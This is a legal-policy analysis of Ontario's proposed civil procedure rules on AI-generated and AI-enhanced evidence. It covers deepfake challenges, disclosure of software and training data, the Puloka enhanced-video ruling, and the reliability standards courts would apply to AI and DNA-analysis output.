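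The rule on unacknowledged AI evidence is the hardest to fit within the Committee's rule-making power. The Committee's best argument is probably that the cyclist must disclose the voice message before trial, so a rule on whether it is admissible is a rule on the admissibility of "disclosure". But that phrase more naturally refers to using answers and documents obtained through discovery than to every recording the parties exchange. An opponent could add that the legislature had no reason to mention admissibility in two specific places if "the conduct of trials" already covered it everywhere.

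Past practice gives the Committee some support. In 2022 it changed the test for permission to admit evidence at trial, as part of an effort to stop late expert reports from delaying trials. However, excluding a recording because it may be fake concerns the quality of the evidence rather than its timing, and so is much closer to what Kelly considered off limits.

The Committee could strengthen its position by writing the rule as a step in discovery, with a deadline for raising a challenge and an early hearing to decide it. An early hearing would also fit Lauwers's view that someone other than the trial judge should decide whether an item is a deepfake.

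### If the rule conflicts with the Evidence Act

Even if the list is broad enough, under section 66(3) the Committee cannot make rules that "conflict with an Act", though its rules may supplement an Act on practice and procedure. The power to alter substantive law therefore covers judge-made law but not statutes. Regulations also ordinarily give way to statutes they contradict. The Evidence Act is hard to avoid because section 2, in the Government of Ontario's published text, applies it to all actions and other matters within the legislature's jurisdiction.

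The deepfake rule may conflict with that Act, depending on wording that is not yet public. Suppose the driver shows that the voice message could reasonably be AI-generated, and the cyclist must respond with evidence that it is authentic. If the rule requires only some evidence, the cyclist's testimony about the number and the voice may satisfy both the rule and section 34.1(4) of the Act, which requires only evidence capable of supporting a finding of authenticity. The rule would then not conflict with the Act, but it would achieve little, because the cyclist already has to produce such evidence.

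If the cyclist must prove authenticity on a balance of probabilities, the same testimony could satisfy the Act but fail under the rule. The cyclist's lawyer would argue that the legislature has decided how much proof of authenticity a party needs to get an electronic record admitted, and that a regulation cannot demand more. The driver's lawyer would reply that the Act does not guarantee admission to every record that passes its test. Judges can still exclude an authenticated record for other reasons, such as prejudicial effect, and the lawyer would say the rule adds another reason.

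The cyclist seems to have the better argument if the rule is written as a test of authenticity, because section 34.1(4) deals with authenticity. The driver's argument is stronger if the rule guides the judge's existing power to exclude prejudicial evidence. The July 2025 proposals took this second approach by weighing the item's probative value against its prejudicial effect, so on this point they may have been legally safer than the later version that Lauwers describes.

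The presumption of inadmissibility is a separate step that applies only after the court has found that the item is undisclosed AI content. It creates little difficulty for the voice message, because a court that has found the message to be synthetic has also found that it is not what the cyclist said it was, and the Act gives no right to have it admitted as the driver's words.

The sharpened dashcam video is different, because it could be genuine and still count as undisclosed AI content. Business records may be the hardest case, because section 35 of the Evidence Act makes them admissible if they meet its conditions. If a company filed an AI-written summary of a customer's call without mentioning the AI, the statute could make the summary admissible while the regulation presumed it inadmissible. If the two could not be reconciled, the statute would prevail.

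A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading the rule narrowly, so that it supplements the Act and does not affect records that meet section 35. If it could not, it would apply the Act and disregard the rule to the extent of the conflict. In Circosta, the rule failed even though a committee of judges and lawyers had made it. But someone has to raise the objection in a real case first, and an appeal decision could take years. Until then, a party with a convincing but disputed recording would have good reason to challenge the rule, and a party facing a deepfake could not be sure the rule would protect them.

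The legislature could remove the doubt by amending section 34.1 or by adding evidence to the list in section 66(2). Wilbur's report mentions neither option. Using a rule is attractive because, as Lauwers notes in his essay, the Committee can respond to emerging problems faster than the legislature can. That is a good reason to put the disclosure requirements in a rule. It is a weaker reason to put a stricter test of authenticity in one, because the version that would do most to keep out convincing fakes is also the most likely to exceed the Committee's power.

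### The wider overhaul of the civil rules

While the Subcommittee was drafting, the Civil Rules Review was working on a plan to replace much of the procedure around the proposed rules. Geoffrey Morawetz, then chief justice of the Superior Court, had called for a rewrite of the civil rules in an October 2022 speech (Semple, 2026, *Reforming the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario*). He and Downey launched the Review in 2024.

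The Civil Rules Review's 233-page *Final Policy Report* (2025) was released in December, although the cover letter from the review's co-chairs, Justice Cary Boswell and the lawyer Allison Speigel, is dated 31 October 2025. BLG's *A New Era For Civil Litigation In Ontario* (2026) gives the release date as 15 December, while Rose's *CRR Working Group Proposes Landmark Reforms to Court-Annexed ADR* (2026) gives it as 19 December. One of the co-chairs said in November that further public consultation was unlikely, according to Law Times' *Final report on civil rules reform strikes middle ground after feedback*.

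Two of its recommendations would affect AI evidence directly. At present, parties must disclose documents relevant to the case. The Review would instead require each party to disclose only what it relies on, plus any documents that it knows its opponent would need. Osler's *New Rules Of Civil Procedure On The Horizon* (2026) explains that parties would exchange these documents and their witness statements early in the case, which the Review calls the "up-front evidence model".

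The other recommendation would shorten the oral examinations in which lawyers question the opposing party before trial, which are currently limited to seven hours. Osler reports a new limit of 90 minutes on the full-trial track, which would be open to claims over $500,000. Most smaller claims would go through a summary track, where examinations would take place only in exceptional circumstances. Wilbur instead reports a limit of about three hours in most cases. Either limit would be a large cut, though less drastic than the Review's original idea of abolishing the examinations.

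These changes would both help and hurt the driver. The cyclist relies on the voice message, so the cyclist would have to disclose it near the start of the case, along with a statement from whoever received it. That would give the driver's lawyer more time to find an expert and prepare a challenge. But the driver would probably receive less material to compare with the message. The cyclist's other messages and earlier copies of the file might be relevant, but the cyclist might not rely on them or know that the driver needs them.

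The driver would also have less opportunity to ask about them. Wilbur quotes Emily Hazlett, the class action defence lawyer, who told Canadian Lawyer that litigators should ask of an important recording "where does this file come from?", whether the original still exists, and what metadata there is (the information stored with a file, such as when someone created it). If the claim were for $300,000, the driver's lawyer would normally have no oral examination in which to ask the cyclist these questions. Yet under the October 2026 summary, the driver would have to show that the message could reasonably have been AI-generated before the cyclist had to answer. Shorter discovery would make that harder unless the AI rules gave the driver a separate right to the original file and its history.

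Manning expects lawyers to do their e-discovery work (finding and reviewing electronic documents) earlier in the case if the government adopts the Review's model in full. She doubts the total amount of work will shrink, because lawyers will still have to collect their clients' documents to decide which ones to rely on. If she is right, the start of a case is also the natural time to check a client's recordings for signs of AI. A lawyer who skips that check could build the case on a recording that the court later excludes.

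For now, the larger changes are on hold. In their *Statement* of 28 May 2026, Downey and Morawetz promised to explore the up-front evidence model and the system of tracks, and to introduce reforms in stages. They listed eleven smaller changes for 2026, none of which concerns AI evidence or replaces the current approach to disclosure. One would make it easier to resolve disputes over questions that a party refuses to answer during examinations for discovery, which suggests that those examinations will continue for some time. On 30 November, Semple asked whether it was too soon to say that the Review, after an ambitious start, would end with little to show for it.

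In September 2025, the Toronto Lawyers' Association complained in a letter that the Subcommittee's July paper did not address how the AI rules "are connected to, or will operate alongside" the overhaul, Law Times reported. The Committee describes the two bodies on its web page as working "hand in glove", and the original plan was for it to approve the Review's reforms as well. These ties make coordination possible, but they don't explain how the AI rules will fit with the overhaul.

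The delay has made the complaint less urgent, since the AI rules could now take effect under the existing discovery system, which gives a party more material for exposing a fake. But if Ontario later adopts reliance-based disclosure, the Committee will have to decide whether a party who suspects a deepfake should receive more disclosure than the new model normally provides.

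## What a party must disclose about evidence made with AI

Ordinary discovery gives the other side the documents in a case, including recordings. The Subcommittee also wants a party that offers evidence made with AI to explain what software made it and why the result should be trusted. This requirement would apply only if the software meets the definition of AI.

### What counts as AI

In July 2025 the Subcommittee proposed defining AI as technologies that "replicate human intelligence" when they process information and carry out cognitive tasks, such as perceiving, learning, reasoning, and understanding and generating language.

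A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, easily fits the definition because it generates language. A simple risk score is harder to classify. For example, an insurer might predict a driver's chance of another collision by adding up points for age, mileage and past accidents. A clerk could do this by hand, and few people would call the sum a replica of human intelligence. The Law Commission of Ontario thinks the definition would exclude many such systems, even when a party relies on their predictions in court.

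It is unclear whether the definition covers video sharpeners. Many sharpeners learn from example images, and "learning" is on the Subcommittee's list of tasks, but people don't sharpen a blurred picture by working out its missing pixels. The Commission worries that the definition could exclude even some software that makes deepfakes. That reading seems too narrow, because the listed tasks are only examples, but a party who wanted to avoid disclosure could argue for it.

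The Ontario Bar Association proposed changing "replicate" to "emulate" in the Subcommittee's definition. It traces the definition to the Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, whose original used "emulate". The association prefers that word because AI only mimics human thought, by predicting words and sequences of words. The change is worth making, since a party could otherwise argue that no existing program replicates human intelligence and that the rule therefore covers nothing. But it doesn't help much with the risk score or the sharpener, which don't obviously imitate human thought either.

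The Law Commission would instead adopt the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which says an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions, recommendations, predictions and content. This definition doesn't compare AI with human minds. Ontario's legislature has already adopted a matching definition in the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024. The Commission also wanted the rule to require a review of the definition every two years.

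| Tool | July 2025 wording | With "emulate" | OECD wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Yes, unless a court reads "replicate" strictly | Yes | Yes |
| Risk score with fixed points | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Video sharpener trained on other images | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |

It is unclear whether the risk score meets the OECD definition of AI, because the definition uses the word "infers". *Increasing AI in litigation* (Naudie, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) contrasts machine learning, which makes probabilistic inferences, with a deterministic calculation in Excel. If courts followed that distinction, the definition would cover a score whose weights a program had learned from past claims, but not a formula with fixed points. The distinction is sensible because the other side can check a fixed formula by hand.

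Naudie and colleagues, who practise at Osler, also note that the definitions under consideration differ from those in the European Union's AI Act and Ontario's employment legislation. They warn that such differences leave parties unsure when they have to disclose. That uncertainty could now harm a party more than it would have in July 2025, because under the October 2026 summary, undisclosed AI content is presumptively inadmissible. Someone who doesn't realize that a phone app uses AI could have a genuine recording excluded. Wilbur's account of the summary includes no definition of AI.

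### Generated and enhanced evidence

The July 2025 disclosure provision covered evidence "generated in whole or in part" by a system using AI, while the provision on fabrication covered evidence "generated or modified" by one. The Law Commission wanted "generated or modified" in both, so that a party would have to disclose using AI to enhance a genuine recording. Its suggested replacement also leaves out the words "using artificial intelligence", presumably by mistake. Read literally, it would apply to a cropped photograph or a spreadsheet total.

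Fan, the law professor whose distinction the Commission adopted, gives examples of enhancement such as clarifying blurry video, enlarging an image, improving sound and adding arrows to help viewers follow people in a video. The risks vary widely, because an arrow leaves the underlying recording unchanged, while clarifying a blurry face could replace most of what the camera captured.

Resch explains in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that the important difference is where the added detail comes from. Suppose someone enlarges a video frame to four times its width and height. The new frame has 16 times as many pixels, so software has to supply about 15 of every 16. A traditional method called nearest neighbour copies the closest original pixel into each gap, and another, bicubic scaling, calculates a value from the surrounding pixels. Both use published formulas, so another analyst can repeat the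 work, and neither adds material from outside the recording.

A generative program predicts the missing detail from patterns it learned from other images. It might turn a red smear into a crisp traffic light partly because its training images contained crisp traffic lights. Resch cites a 2024 study, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proving that the minimum uncertainty about the true scene grows as the output of such programs looks more realistic. A jury could easily assume that a clearer picture is more accurate.

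A Washington state court considered this kind of enhancement in Washington v. Puloka (2024). Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting that a bystander had filmed on an iPhone. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, the defence said the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation before he fired in self-defence. The ten-second recording was blurry, so the defence hired a videographer who enhanced it with the commercial program Topaz Video AI. The original was already in evidence, and the defence wanted the jury to see the enhanced version too.

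The videographer acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He didn't know what videos the program had been trained on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary. The prosecution called a certified forensic video analyst, who testified that the program had increased the number of pixels by a factor of about 16, removed some of the original information, and changed the shapes and colours of objects.

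The judge excluded the enhanced version. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the court applied the Frye test, under which a new technique must be generally accepted by the relevant scientists. The judge held that these were forensic video analysts, who had not peer-reviewed or accepted the method and could not reproduce its results. The judge also found that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and that disputes over it could become a "trial within a trial". The jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka, who was sentenced to life without parole.

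Bicubic scaling to the same size would have added just as many pixels, so the 16-fold increase is a weaker objection than it sounds. The stronger objection was that nobody in court could explain how the program chose the pixels it added. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks Puloka shows how courts can make the burden of proof "unduly onerous" by applying several tests to the same evidence. That criticism has some merit, but the defence failed on fairly basic points, and the jury still had the recording without the enhancement. A forensic analyst with a properly tested program might get an enhancement admitted.

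Puloka is a good argument for the Commission's wording because the defence disclosed the enhancement and the underlying recording was real. If the disclosure rule covered only "generated" evidence, a party in the same position could say that the camera had generated the video and the software had merely modified it. An Ontario judge would not have to follow Puloka, a single trial ruling from another country. Schlegel, in *Beyond Deepfakes*, writes from experience as an American judge that even openly enhanced evidence can mislead, and Matthewman, a US magistrate judge, wants new procedures for enhanced as well as generated evidence.

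The issue could come up often, because the word "modified" might cover a lot of video evidence. *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) reports that more than 80% of US court cases depend to some degree on video. That figure doesn't measure how often anyone enhances the video with AI, and Ontario's civil courts may differ.

### The three items in the July 2025 duty

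Under the July 2025 proposals, the proponent had to identify the software and the categories of data used to train it, and supply evidence that its output was valid and reliable. Grossman and Grimm (2025) proposed a similar rule for American courts in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*. Unlike Ontario's July text, their rule would require the proponent to disclose the algorithms, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Courts at the Crossroads*.

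A party that used commercial software can usually name it. The Law Commission notes that identifying the software doesn't appear to require disclosing its source code or the other information an opponent would need to assess it. Still, an opponent who has only the name could look for the manual, published tests and known faults. The vendor's advice may be enough to raise doubts. After the dispute in Puloka, a spokesperson for Topaz Labs said the company "strongly" recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal work.

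The program's name alone doesn't show how someone used it. Resch advises opponents to ask for the exact version, the settings and any activity logs, and to find out whether the user made several attempts and why they chose the version they submitted. Some programs can produce different results from the same footage, so the cyclist could keep running the dashcam video through a sharpening program until the traffic light looked red, and the program's name wouldn't reveal the earlier attempts.

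The item on training data would often produce an answer that complied with the rule but wasn't useful. The cyclist could write "photographs and videos", which are categories of data. The Commission lists what an opponent would more likely need, including where the data came from, when and how it was collected and labelled, and whether it included synthetic (computer-generated) data. For the dashcam video, the driver would want to know whether the program was trained on footage of traffic lights at night.

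Most customers can't answer such questions unless the vendor publishes the information. The videographer in Puloka used the program professionally and knew nothing about its training data. Vendors may also consider the details trade secrets. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) describes how American courts can protect trade secrets by sealing records, limiting who may see them, or having the judge inspect them in private. Those measures help when someone in the case has the information, but the cyclist doesn't have it.

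A strict rule might eventually persuade vendors to publish more about their tools. The National Law Review, discussing a proposed American rule on machine-generated evidence, predicts that courts may exclude output even from accurate tools if the vendors withhold training data, error rates and validation studies. A company that sells collision software to expert witnesses would have good reason to publish this information, but the maker of a popular video app probably wouldn't, because few of its customers are in court.

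**Validity and reliability.** The third item is the most useful to an opponent and the hardest for an ordinary user to supply. An expert could test the sharpener on night footage in which the colour of the light is known, but the cyclist would have to pay for it. The Law Commission points out that nobody has settled what "valid and reliable" means for AI, and that systems can perform very differently outside the laboratory. Strong results on daytime footage would therefore be little evidence that the sharpener works on a blurred light at dusk.

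### From a duty to a discretion

The July 2025 text required a party who put forward AI evidence to supply all three items, using the word "shall". The December 2025 version kept the wording of the third item, according to the passage Lindsay quotes. By October 2026 the requirement seems to have become discretionary. Wilbur reports that a court "may require" all three items, along with the inputs and the prompts.

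"May require" is Wilbur's wording, not the rule's, and elsewhere he describes only the disclosure of prompts as left to the judge's discretion. The final text could therefore require parties to disclose everything on the list except prompts. But if "may require" applies to the whole list, the change would affect how disclosure begins, how much a party must disclose, and how easily parties can prepare.

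If disclosure is mandatory, the driver receives the information without asking, but if it is discretionary, the driver's lawyer has to request it or the judge has to raise the matter. An experienced lawyer would routinely ask. A driver without a lawyer might not know that sharpening software can invent detail, and so might see no reason to ask.

Discretion also lets the judge match the request to the dispute. Demanding training data would be wasteful for automatic captions that both sides accept, or for an AI-sharpened photograph of a dent that everyone can see on the car. The July duty had no exception for such cases. But judges may ask for different things in similar cases, and a proponent who can't predict the request must either gather everything in advance or risk a delay. A party who disagrees with the judge's choice would probably find it hard to appeal, because appeal courts usually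 defer to discretionary decisions about procedure.

The longer October list partly addresses the Law Commission's 2025 concern that the July items could become the legal standard for disclosure, even though they often wouldn't give an opponent enough information to challenge an AI system. The Commission wanted courts to have the power to order more disclosure.

"Inputs" may be the most valuable addition. When software enhances a recording, the input is the original, which an analyst can compare with the enhanced version frame by frame. The driver could probably get the original through ordinary discovery today because it is relevant to the case, but that would be less certain if Ontario required parties to disclose mainly what they rely on.

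None of this works if the opponent doesn't know that anyone used AI. Resch's *Digital Parallel Construction* warns American defence lawyers about AI processing that prosecutors never disclose and police never mention in their reports. Ontario's presumption against undisclosed AI content would discourage such omissions, and a proponent in doubt would do well to disclose. But the presumption applies only after the court has found undisclosed AI content, so a party who expects no one to notice has much less reason to disclose it.

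### Witnesses who can't explain the software

The Ontario Bar Association supported the July duty in general but thought it was too demanding for lay witnesses, who testify about facts and not as experts. It argued that ordinary people should be able to testify about relying on AI, in their own defence or to prove their losses, even if they can't answer questions about the program.

The objection is strongest when the accuracy of the output doesn't matter. Suppose the driver testifies to changing lanes because a navigation app warned of an obstruction ahead. The driver offers the warning to explain the decision, which it does even if the road was clear. Proof that the app is reliable might help show that trusting it was reasonable, but the driver shouldn't need that proof to tell the court what happened.

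Proof of loss is different because it depends on an accurate figure. If the cyclist uses an AI bookkeeping app to calculate lost income and offers the total as the amount the driver owes, the driver should be able to test that total, preferably by checking it against invoices and bank records. An exception for evidence of reliance would therefore be easier to justify than one for lay witnesses in general.

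For other cases, the association suggested two ways to avoid hiring an expert every time. One is a whitelist of programs whose output a court would accept under stated conditions, such as the court being satisfied that the party had used the correct inputs and prompts. The association compared this with how courts have implicitly accepted commercial case databases and AI systems that sort files for document review.

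A whitelist could work for a narrow program that does the same job every time. It suits general-purpose AI less well, because the same model may summarize an invoice accurately and misread a photograph. A case database is also easier to check, since anyone who doubts its copy of a decision can find another. Someone would have to update the list as vendors released new versions, and the Committee is poorly placed to do this because it meets infrequently and has no seat for a technical expert. The condition about correct inputs could also bring back much of the dispute the list was meant to avoid.

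The association also suggests a reusable certificate. An expert in computer science or AI would certify that a program gives valid and reliable results when used properly, or under listed conditions, and the vendor could supply the same certificate in many cases. The court would presumptively accept the output without hearing from the expert, unless the other side wanted to challenge the certificate.

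Certificates already save money under other Ontario rules. According to the Court of Appeal for Ontario, lawyers have been able since January 2023 to certify that they delivered court documents, instead of swearing an affidavit. But those lawyers certify a simple fact, often something they did themselves. An expert certifying a program would be predicting how it will perform for other people, and the vendor selling it might choose the expert.

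Even so, certificates look more promising than a whitelist, because each could be limited to a software version, a task and the conditions under which the expert tested it. A certificate for enlarging licence plates in daylight would not cover a traffic light at dusk. The lack of a certificate could also be informative. For example, Topaz Labs would be very unlikely to commission one for courtroom use after its statement about Puloka.

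Both ideas would move some of the cost from the proponent to the opponent. At present the cyclist might have to pay an expert to support the software, but with a certificate the driver would have to pay one to challenge it.

### Time and the original file

The July duty set no deadline. The Law Commission proposed that parties identify their use of AI when they produce the evidence, so the other side would have time to investigate the technology and find experts. It was particularly concerned about injunctions (orders to do or stop doing something), which a court may have to decide quickly and sometimes without hearing from the other side.

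The 2021 murder trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin shows the risk of disputing evidence late. Quinn Emanuel recounts an argument over whether zooming in on a video might generate new pixels and so alter the image. The prosecution said zooming doesn't change the underlying pixels. The judge, who said he knew "less than anyone in the room about all of this stuff", told the prosecution to produce an expert "within minutes". It couldn't, and he withheld the enlarged video. With a few weeks' notice, an analyst could have identified the enlargement method and compared the result with the original.

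For enhanced evidence, the Commission also wanted the proponent to identify the enhanced portions, describe the steps taken, and provide both the original and the enhanced version. This would help opponents more than a list of training data would, and whoever enhanced the evidence should have everything required. The main difficulty arises when someone other than the proponent did the work. If the cyclist received an already sharpened clip from a stranger, the original may be gone, and the rule would need to let the cyclist explain that.

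The Commission's last suggestion was that a court could order further information if a party "has reason to challenge" the evidence's authenticity. That protects proponents from speculative requests, but an opponent may need the information to find a reason. "Authenticity" is also too narrow, because the driver might accept that the dashcam video is real and still have good reason to ask how the light became red.

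### Parties who can't afford an expert

Disclosure helps only if the other side can use it. The Law Commission argued that anyone who challenges proof of validity and reliability will need well-funded lawyers with technical knowledge, which puts poorer and self-represented parties at a disadvantage against a richer opponent with AI evidence. Lindsay raised a related concern about motions to test a system for bias, arguing that few litigants are likely to have information about the other side's system and that the burden would fall disproportionately on people without lawyers and on racialized, Indigenous and low-income communities.

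The expense can arise from ordinary evidence. In NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), an article from an American association of court leaders, the law professor Rebecca Delfino says a party to a civil case will need some kind of expert even for a photograph altered to turn a frown into a smile. NAPCO adds that nobody has settled who should pay when a family court has to decide whether a photograph of bruises is real. Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* raises a similar concern about the cost of contesting digital evidence.

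The Commission proposed a clause requiring courts to "consider the impact on access to justice" when they interpret and apply the rules on disclosure, fabrication and expert evidence. The clause fits the Committee's stated aim of improving access to justice, but it may not change much, because Rule 1.04 already requires courts to interpret the civil rules so as to reach the just, fastest and least expensive result on the merits. The Commission accepts that rules alone can't solve the problem.

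The clause could also support opposite results. If a large insurer offers a risk score against an unrepresented driver, access to justice is a reason to demand full proof from the insurer. The same demand might keep out an unrepresented cyclist's best evidence, such as a video cleaned up with a free app. A judge could reasonably ask more of the insurer, but the proposed clause includes no such distinction.

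More specific measures would probably help more. A judge could have the wealthier party pay for an initial test of the software, or appoint one independent expert instead of expecting each side to hire its own. The Commission also asked for a meeting on access to justice and suggested a public report on how courts use AI evidence under the new rules. Such a report could show whether unrepresented parties ever manage to challenge such evidence. Wilbur's account of the October summary mentions neither an access-to-justice clause nor help with the cost of experts.

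### One dashcam video under both versions

Suppose the cyclist sharpens the dashcam recording with a commercial app. The traffic light is a pale blur in the original but red in the sharpened version. The cyclist tells the court about the app and offers the sharpened version to prove that the driver ran the light.

Under the July 2025 proposals, the lawyers could first dispute whether the duty applied. The cyclist's lawyer would say that the app doesn't replicate human intelligence and that the camera, not the app, generated the recording. The lawyer could also point out that the Subcommittee included "modified" in the fabrication provision but not in this one. The driver's lawyer would reply that the app produced most of the pixels that make the light look red, so AI generated the evidence "in part". The driver has the better argument on the rule's purpose, but the cyclist's argument from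 the wording is reasonable.

If the duty applied, the cyclist would name the app and describe its training data as "images and video", perhaps after emailing the vendor and getting no reply. The cyclist would need an expert to give evidence of validity, and the expert might well have to say what the videographer said in Puloka. The July text didn't say what would happen if a party failed to supply a required item, so the judge would have to decide whether to exclude the video, allow more time or admit it anyway. The text also didn't require the cyclist to hand over the original or the app's settings.

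Because the cyclist is open about using the app, the video would probably count as acknowledged AI evidence under the October 2026 summary, if the final definition covers the app. The driver's lawyer would ask for the whole list. The judge could choose not to pursue training data that only the vendor has, and concentrate on the original recording, the settings and some evidence that the app gets colours right. A forensic analyst could then enlarge the original by a traditional method. If the light were visibly red, the cyclist could rely on that version instead. If it were still a pale smear, the judge would have a strong reason to suspect that the app had added the colour, and could exclude the sharpened version while keeping the original.

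That result depends on someone asking. If the driver had no lawyer and the judge raised no concern, the trier of fact could see a bright red light without hearing that the app might have created it. If the July duty applied, the driver would at least have received the app's name and any evidence the cyclist had that the app worked.

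## How AI output would be proved valid, reliable and fair

Under the July 2025 proposals, a party who openly used AI would usually need only "supporting evidence" that the output was valid and reliable. But if the output would count as expert opinion coming from a person, such as an estimate of a car's speed, a judge could admit it only after finding that it met six requirements.

### The six requirements

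The Law Commission of Ontario says that the first three codify the Supreme Court's test for expert opinion from R. v. Mohan, and that the last three are additions that address AI directly.

| July 2025 requirement | Existing law | Question about the speed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Relevant and material | From Mohan | Does the car's speed matter to who caused the collision? |
| (b) Necessary in assisting the trier of fact | From Mohan | Could a jury work out the speed without help? |
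| (c) No other evidentiary rule excludes it | From Mohan | Does the estimate depend on inadmissible hearsay? |
| (d) Based on sufficiently valid and reliable facts or data | Usually affects weight | Are the measurements of the skid marks right? |
| (e) The product of valid and reliable principles and methods | Courts ask this if the science is novel or contested | Does the program get known speeds right in tests? |
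| (f) A valid and reliable application of those methods to the case | Courts ask this if the science is novel, contested or put to a new use | Does the program suit a crash between a car and a bicycle, and did the expert use it properly? |

Even if the output met all six requirements, the judge could exclude it after weighing its probative value against its prejudicial effect. This weighing resembles the second stage of the existing test for expert evidence.

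The main change is that judges would examine data, method and application every time, not only when the science was new or disputed. For experts in general, the Civil Rules Review proposes to codify the White Burgess criteria and keep requiring proof of scientific reliability only for novel or contested science (Robson, 2026, *Ontario Civil Rules Review*). If Ontario adopted both sets of rules, an engineer who calculated the car's speed by hand with an accepted formula would not have to prove the formula, but one who used an AI program would have to prove the program, even if other courts had accepted it many times. The difference makes sense for a new program, but for an established one the judge should be able to deal with the point in a few minutes.

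Grossman and Grimm avoid the word "accurate" when discussing such tests because it is vague and does not distinguish between separate problems. Grimm often points out that a broken watch is accurate twice a day. A speed program that added 10 km/h to every result would give consistent but wrong estimates. The driver's lawyer would therefore want repeated tests against known speeds, not just proof that the program gives the same answer twice.

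### What proof looks like for a DNA program

Probabilistic genotyping is a good example because laboratories have tested it extensively. It relies on statistical modelling, so it might fall outside the July definition of AI, but Law Times cites it as an example of acknowledged AI evidence. It could matter in a collision case if the car's owner denied driving and an investigator found a mixture of several people's DNA on the airbag.

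*When algorithms testify* explains that the software works out which combinations of contributors could explain the mixture and reports a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10,000 means that the DNA results are 10,000 times more probable if the owner contributed to the mixture than if someone else did instead. It does not mean the odds are 10,000 to one that the owner was driving, because the owner might have touched the airbag after the crash, and the program does not account for that possibility.

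For requirement (d), the judge would look at the data used in the calculation, including the DNA profile from the laboratory and figures on how common each DNA type is in the population. A 2025 study of Portuguese police samples, *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems*, used American figures for Caucasians throughout. A type that is rare in one population can be more common in another, so the party offering the result should explain why its figures suit the people who might have been in the car.

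The evidence on method, requirement (e), is strong. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, describes how 31 laboratories tested STRmix, a leading program, on 2,825 mixtures. The results were consistent across laboratory kits, instruments and proportions of DNA. The review also reports that STRmix and a rival, EuroForMix, usually give likelihood ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other. That gap hardly matters if the ratio is a billion, but it's important if one program gives 50 and the other 5. Agreement is also weaker evidence than a test against known answers, because both programs can rely on the same mistaken assumption.

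A court would also want to know how often the program points to the wrong person, which depends on whether that person is related to the real contributor. Relatives share DNA and are harder to tell apart. *Assessing Adventitious Matches of Non-Donors Related to True Contributors*, another 2025 study, compared DNA mixtures with 202 unrelated people who had not contributed to them, and with 50 simulated siblings and 50 simulated children of each real contributor. If the owner says that a brother was driving, the court would need the error rate for siblings rather than strangers.

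Requirement (f) is about this airbag and this analyst. The analyst makes some of the decisions. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* explains that an expert has to estimate how many people contributed DNA and decide which signals are artifacts of the laboratory process. The judge would want to know how the ratio changes if the analyst assumes three contributors instead of two.

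The tests should also resemble the case. *Stutter Modeling in Probabilistic Genotyping for Forensic DNA Analysis* used 156 sets of samples from real Portuguese police cases because samples made in a laboratory don't fully reproduce the conditions analysts face. But nobody knows for certain who contributed to a real crime sample, so such studies can show how much the choice of program or setting matters but can't directly measure how often the answer is wrong. Measuring that requires samples with known contributors, so a party needs both kinds of study. The Portuguese samples also came from an estimated two or three people, so they would be poor support for a result from a five-person mixture.

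Even when a method performs well in general, each laboratory still has to test it. *Beyond the Core* explains that the manufacturer of a DNA testing kit usually validates it first, and each laboratory then has to validate it on its own equipment. With one kit, researchers found that the manufacturer's filters for a common artifact were inadequate and that laboratories had to calibrate their own. This is a problem for the Ontario Bar Association's idea of a reusable certificate from the vendor, because the certificate could be strong evidence for the method but could not prove that a particular laboratory had applied it properly.

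Accident reconstruction would need different tests. In the Ontario Bar Association's interview *Justice of Ontario’s Top Court Urges Lawyers and Judges to Prepare* (2024), Lauwers gave it as an example of where parties might have to disclose their AI program. The obvious test is to stage a series of crashes, record the true speeds with instruments, and compare them with the program's estimates. This would give a margin of error, which can decide the case. If the program estimates 58 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and is often wrong by 10 km/h, its estimate is weak evidence that the driver was speeding.

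Few tools will have been tested on thousands of samples from dozens of laboratories, as the DNA programs were. If judges required that much testing, they would exclude a lot of useful evidence, which may be why the standard in the July text was "sufficiently" valid and reliable data. Nor should a party always have to explain how a program works inside, because an opaque program with excellent test results is better evidence than a transparent one that nobody has tested. Grossman and Grimm point out that people take aspirin and board planes without understanding them, because others have tested them. They suggest that courts look at testing, peer review, error rates, standards for using the technique and acceptance among scientists.

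### Whether a human expert must testify

The Ontario Bar Association supported the six requirements in principle, so long as they did not allow an AI-generated report into evidence without an expert's testimony. Its main concern was accountability, because a human expert knows the difference between truth and fabrication, understands the seriousness of a court proceeding, and can face consequences for answering dishonestly.

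Lindsay notes that experts in Ontario must sign a form committing to impartiality, disclose the instructions they received, set out their factual assumptions and list the documents they relied on. The other side can then cross-examine them. Robson reports that the Civil Rules Review would also bar experts from the Superior Court after two findings that they breached their duty, and would track those findings in a central registry.

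None of this works on software. A lawyer could question a chatbot, but its replies would be new output and might not describe how it reached the earlier answer. A speed program can't answer questions at all. Neither has a reputation to protect or a duty that a judge could enforce. A court could refuse to accept a program's output again, but that would mainly hurt the next person who used it.

The July text probably did not guarantee a human expert. It restated only three of the four Mohan requirements, omitting the requirement of a properly qualified expert. The remaining requirements all concern the output, and the provision applied to output that would fall under the rules on experts "if testified to by a human witness". That phrase seems to refer to evidence that no human has given.

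The best counterargument relies on requirement (c), which keeps out any output that another rule of evidence would exclude. Mohan's requirement of a qualified expert is arguably such a rule. A judge might well accept that argument, but the point is too important to leave to interpretation. One sentence requiring an expert to adopt the output and testify about it would be enough. The proposed US Rule 707, as Thomson Reuters describes it, applies the standards for experts to machine output offered without an expert witness.

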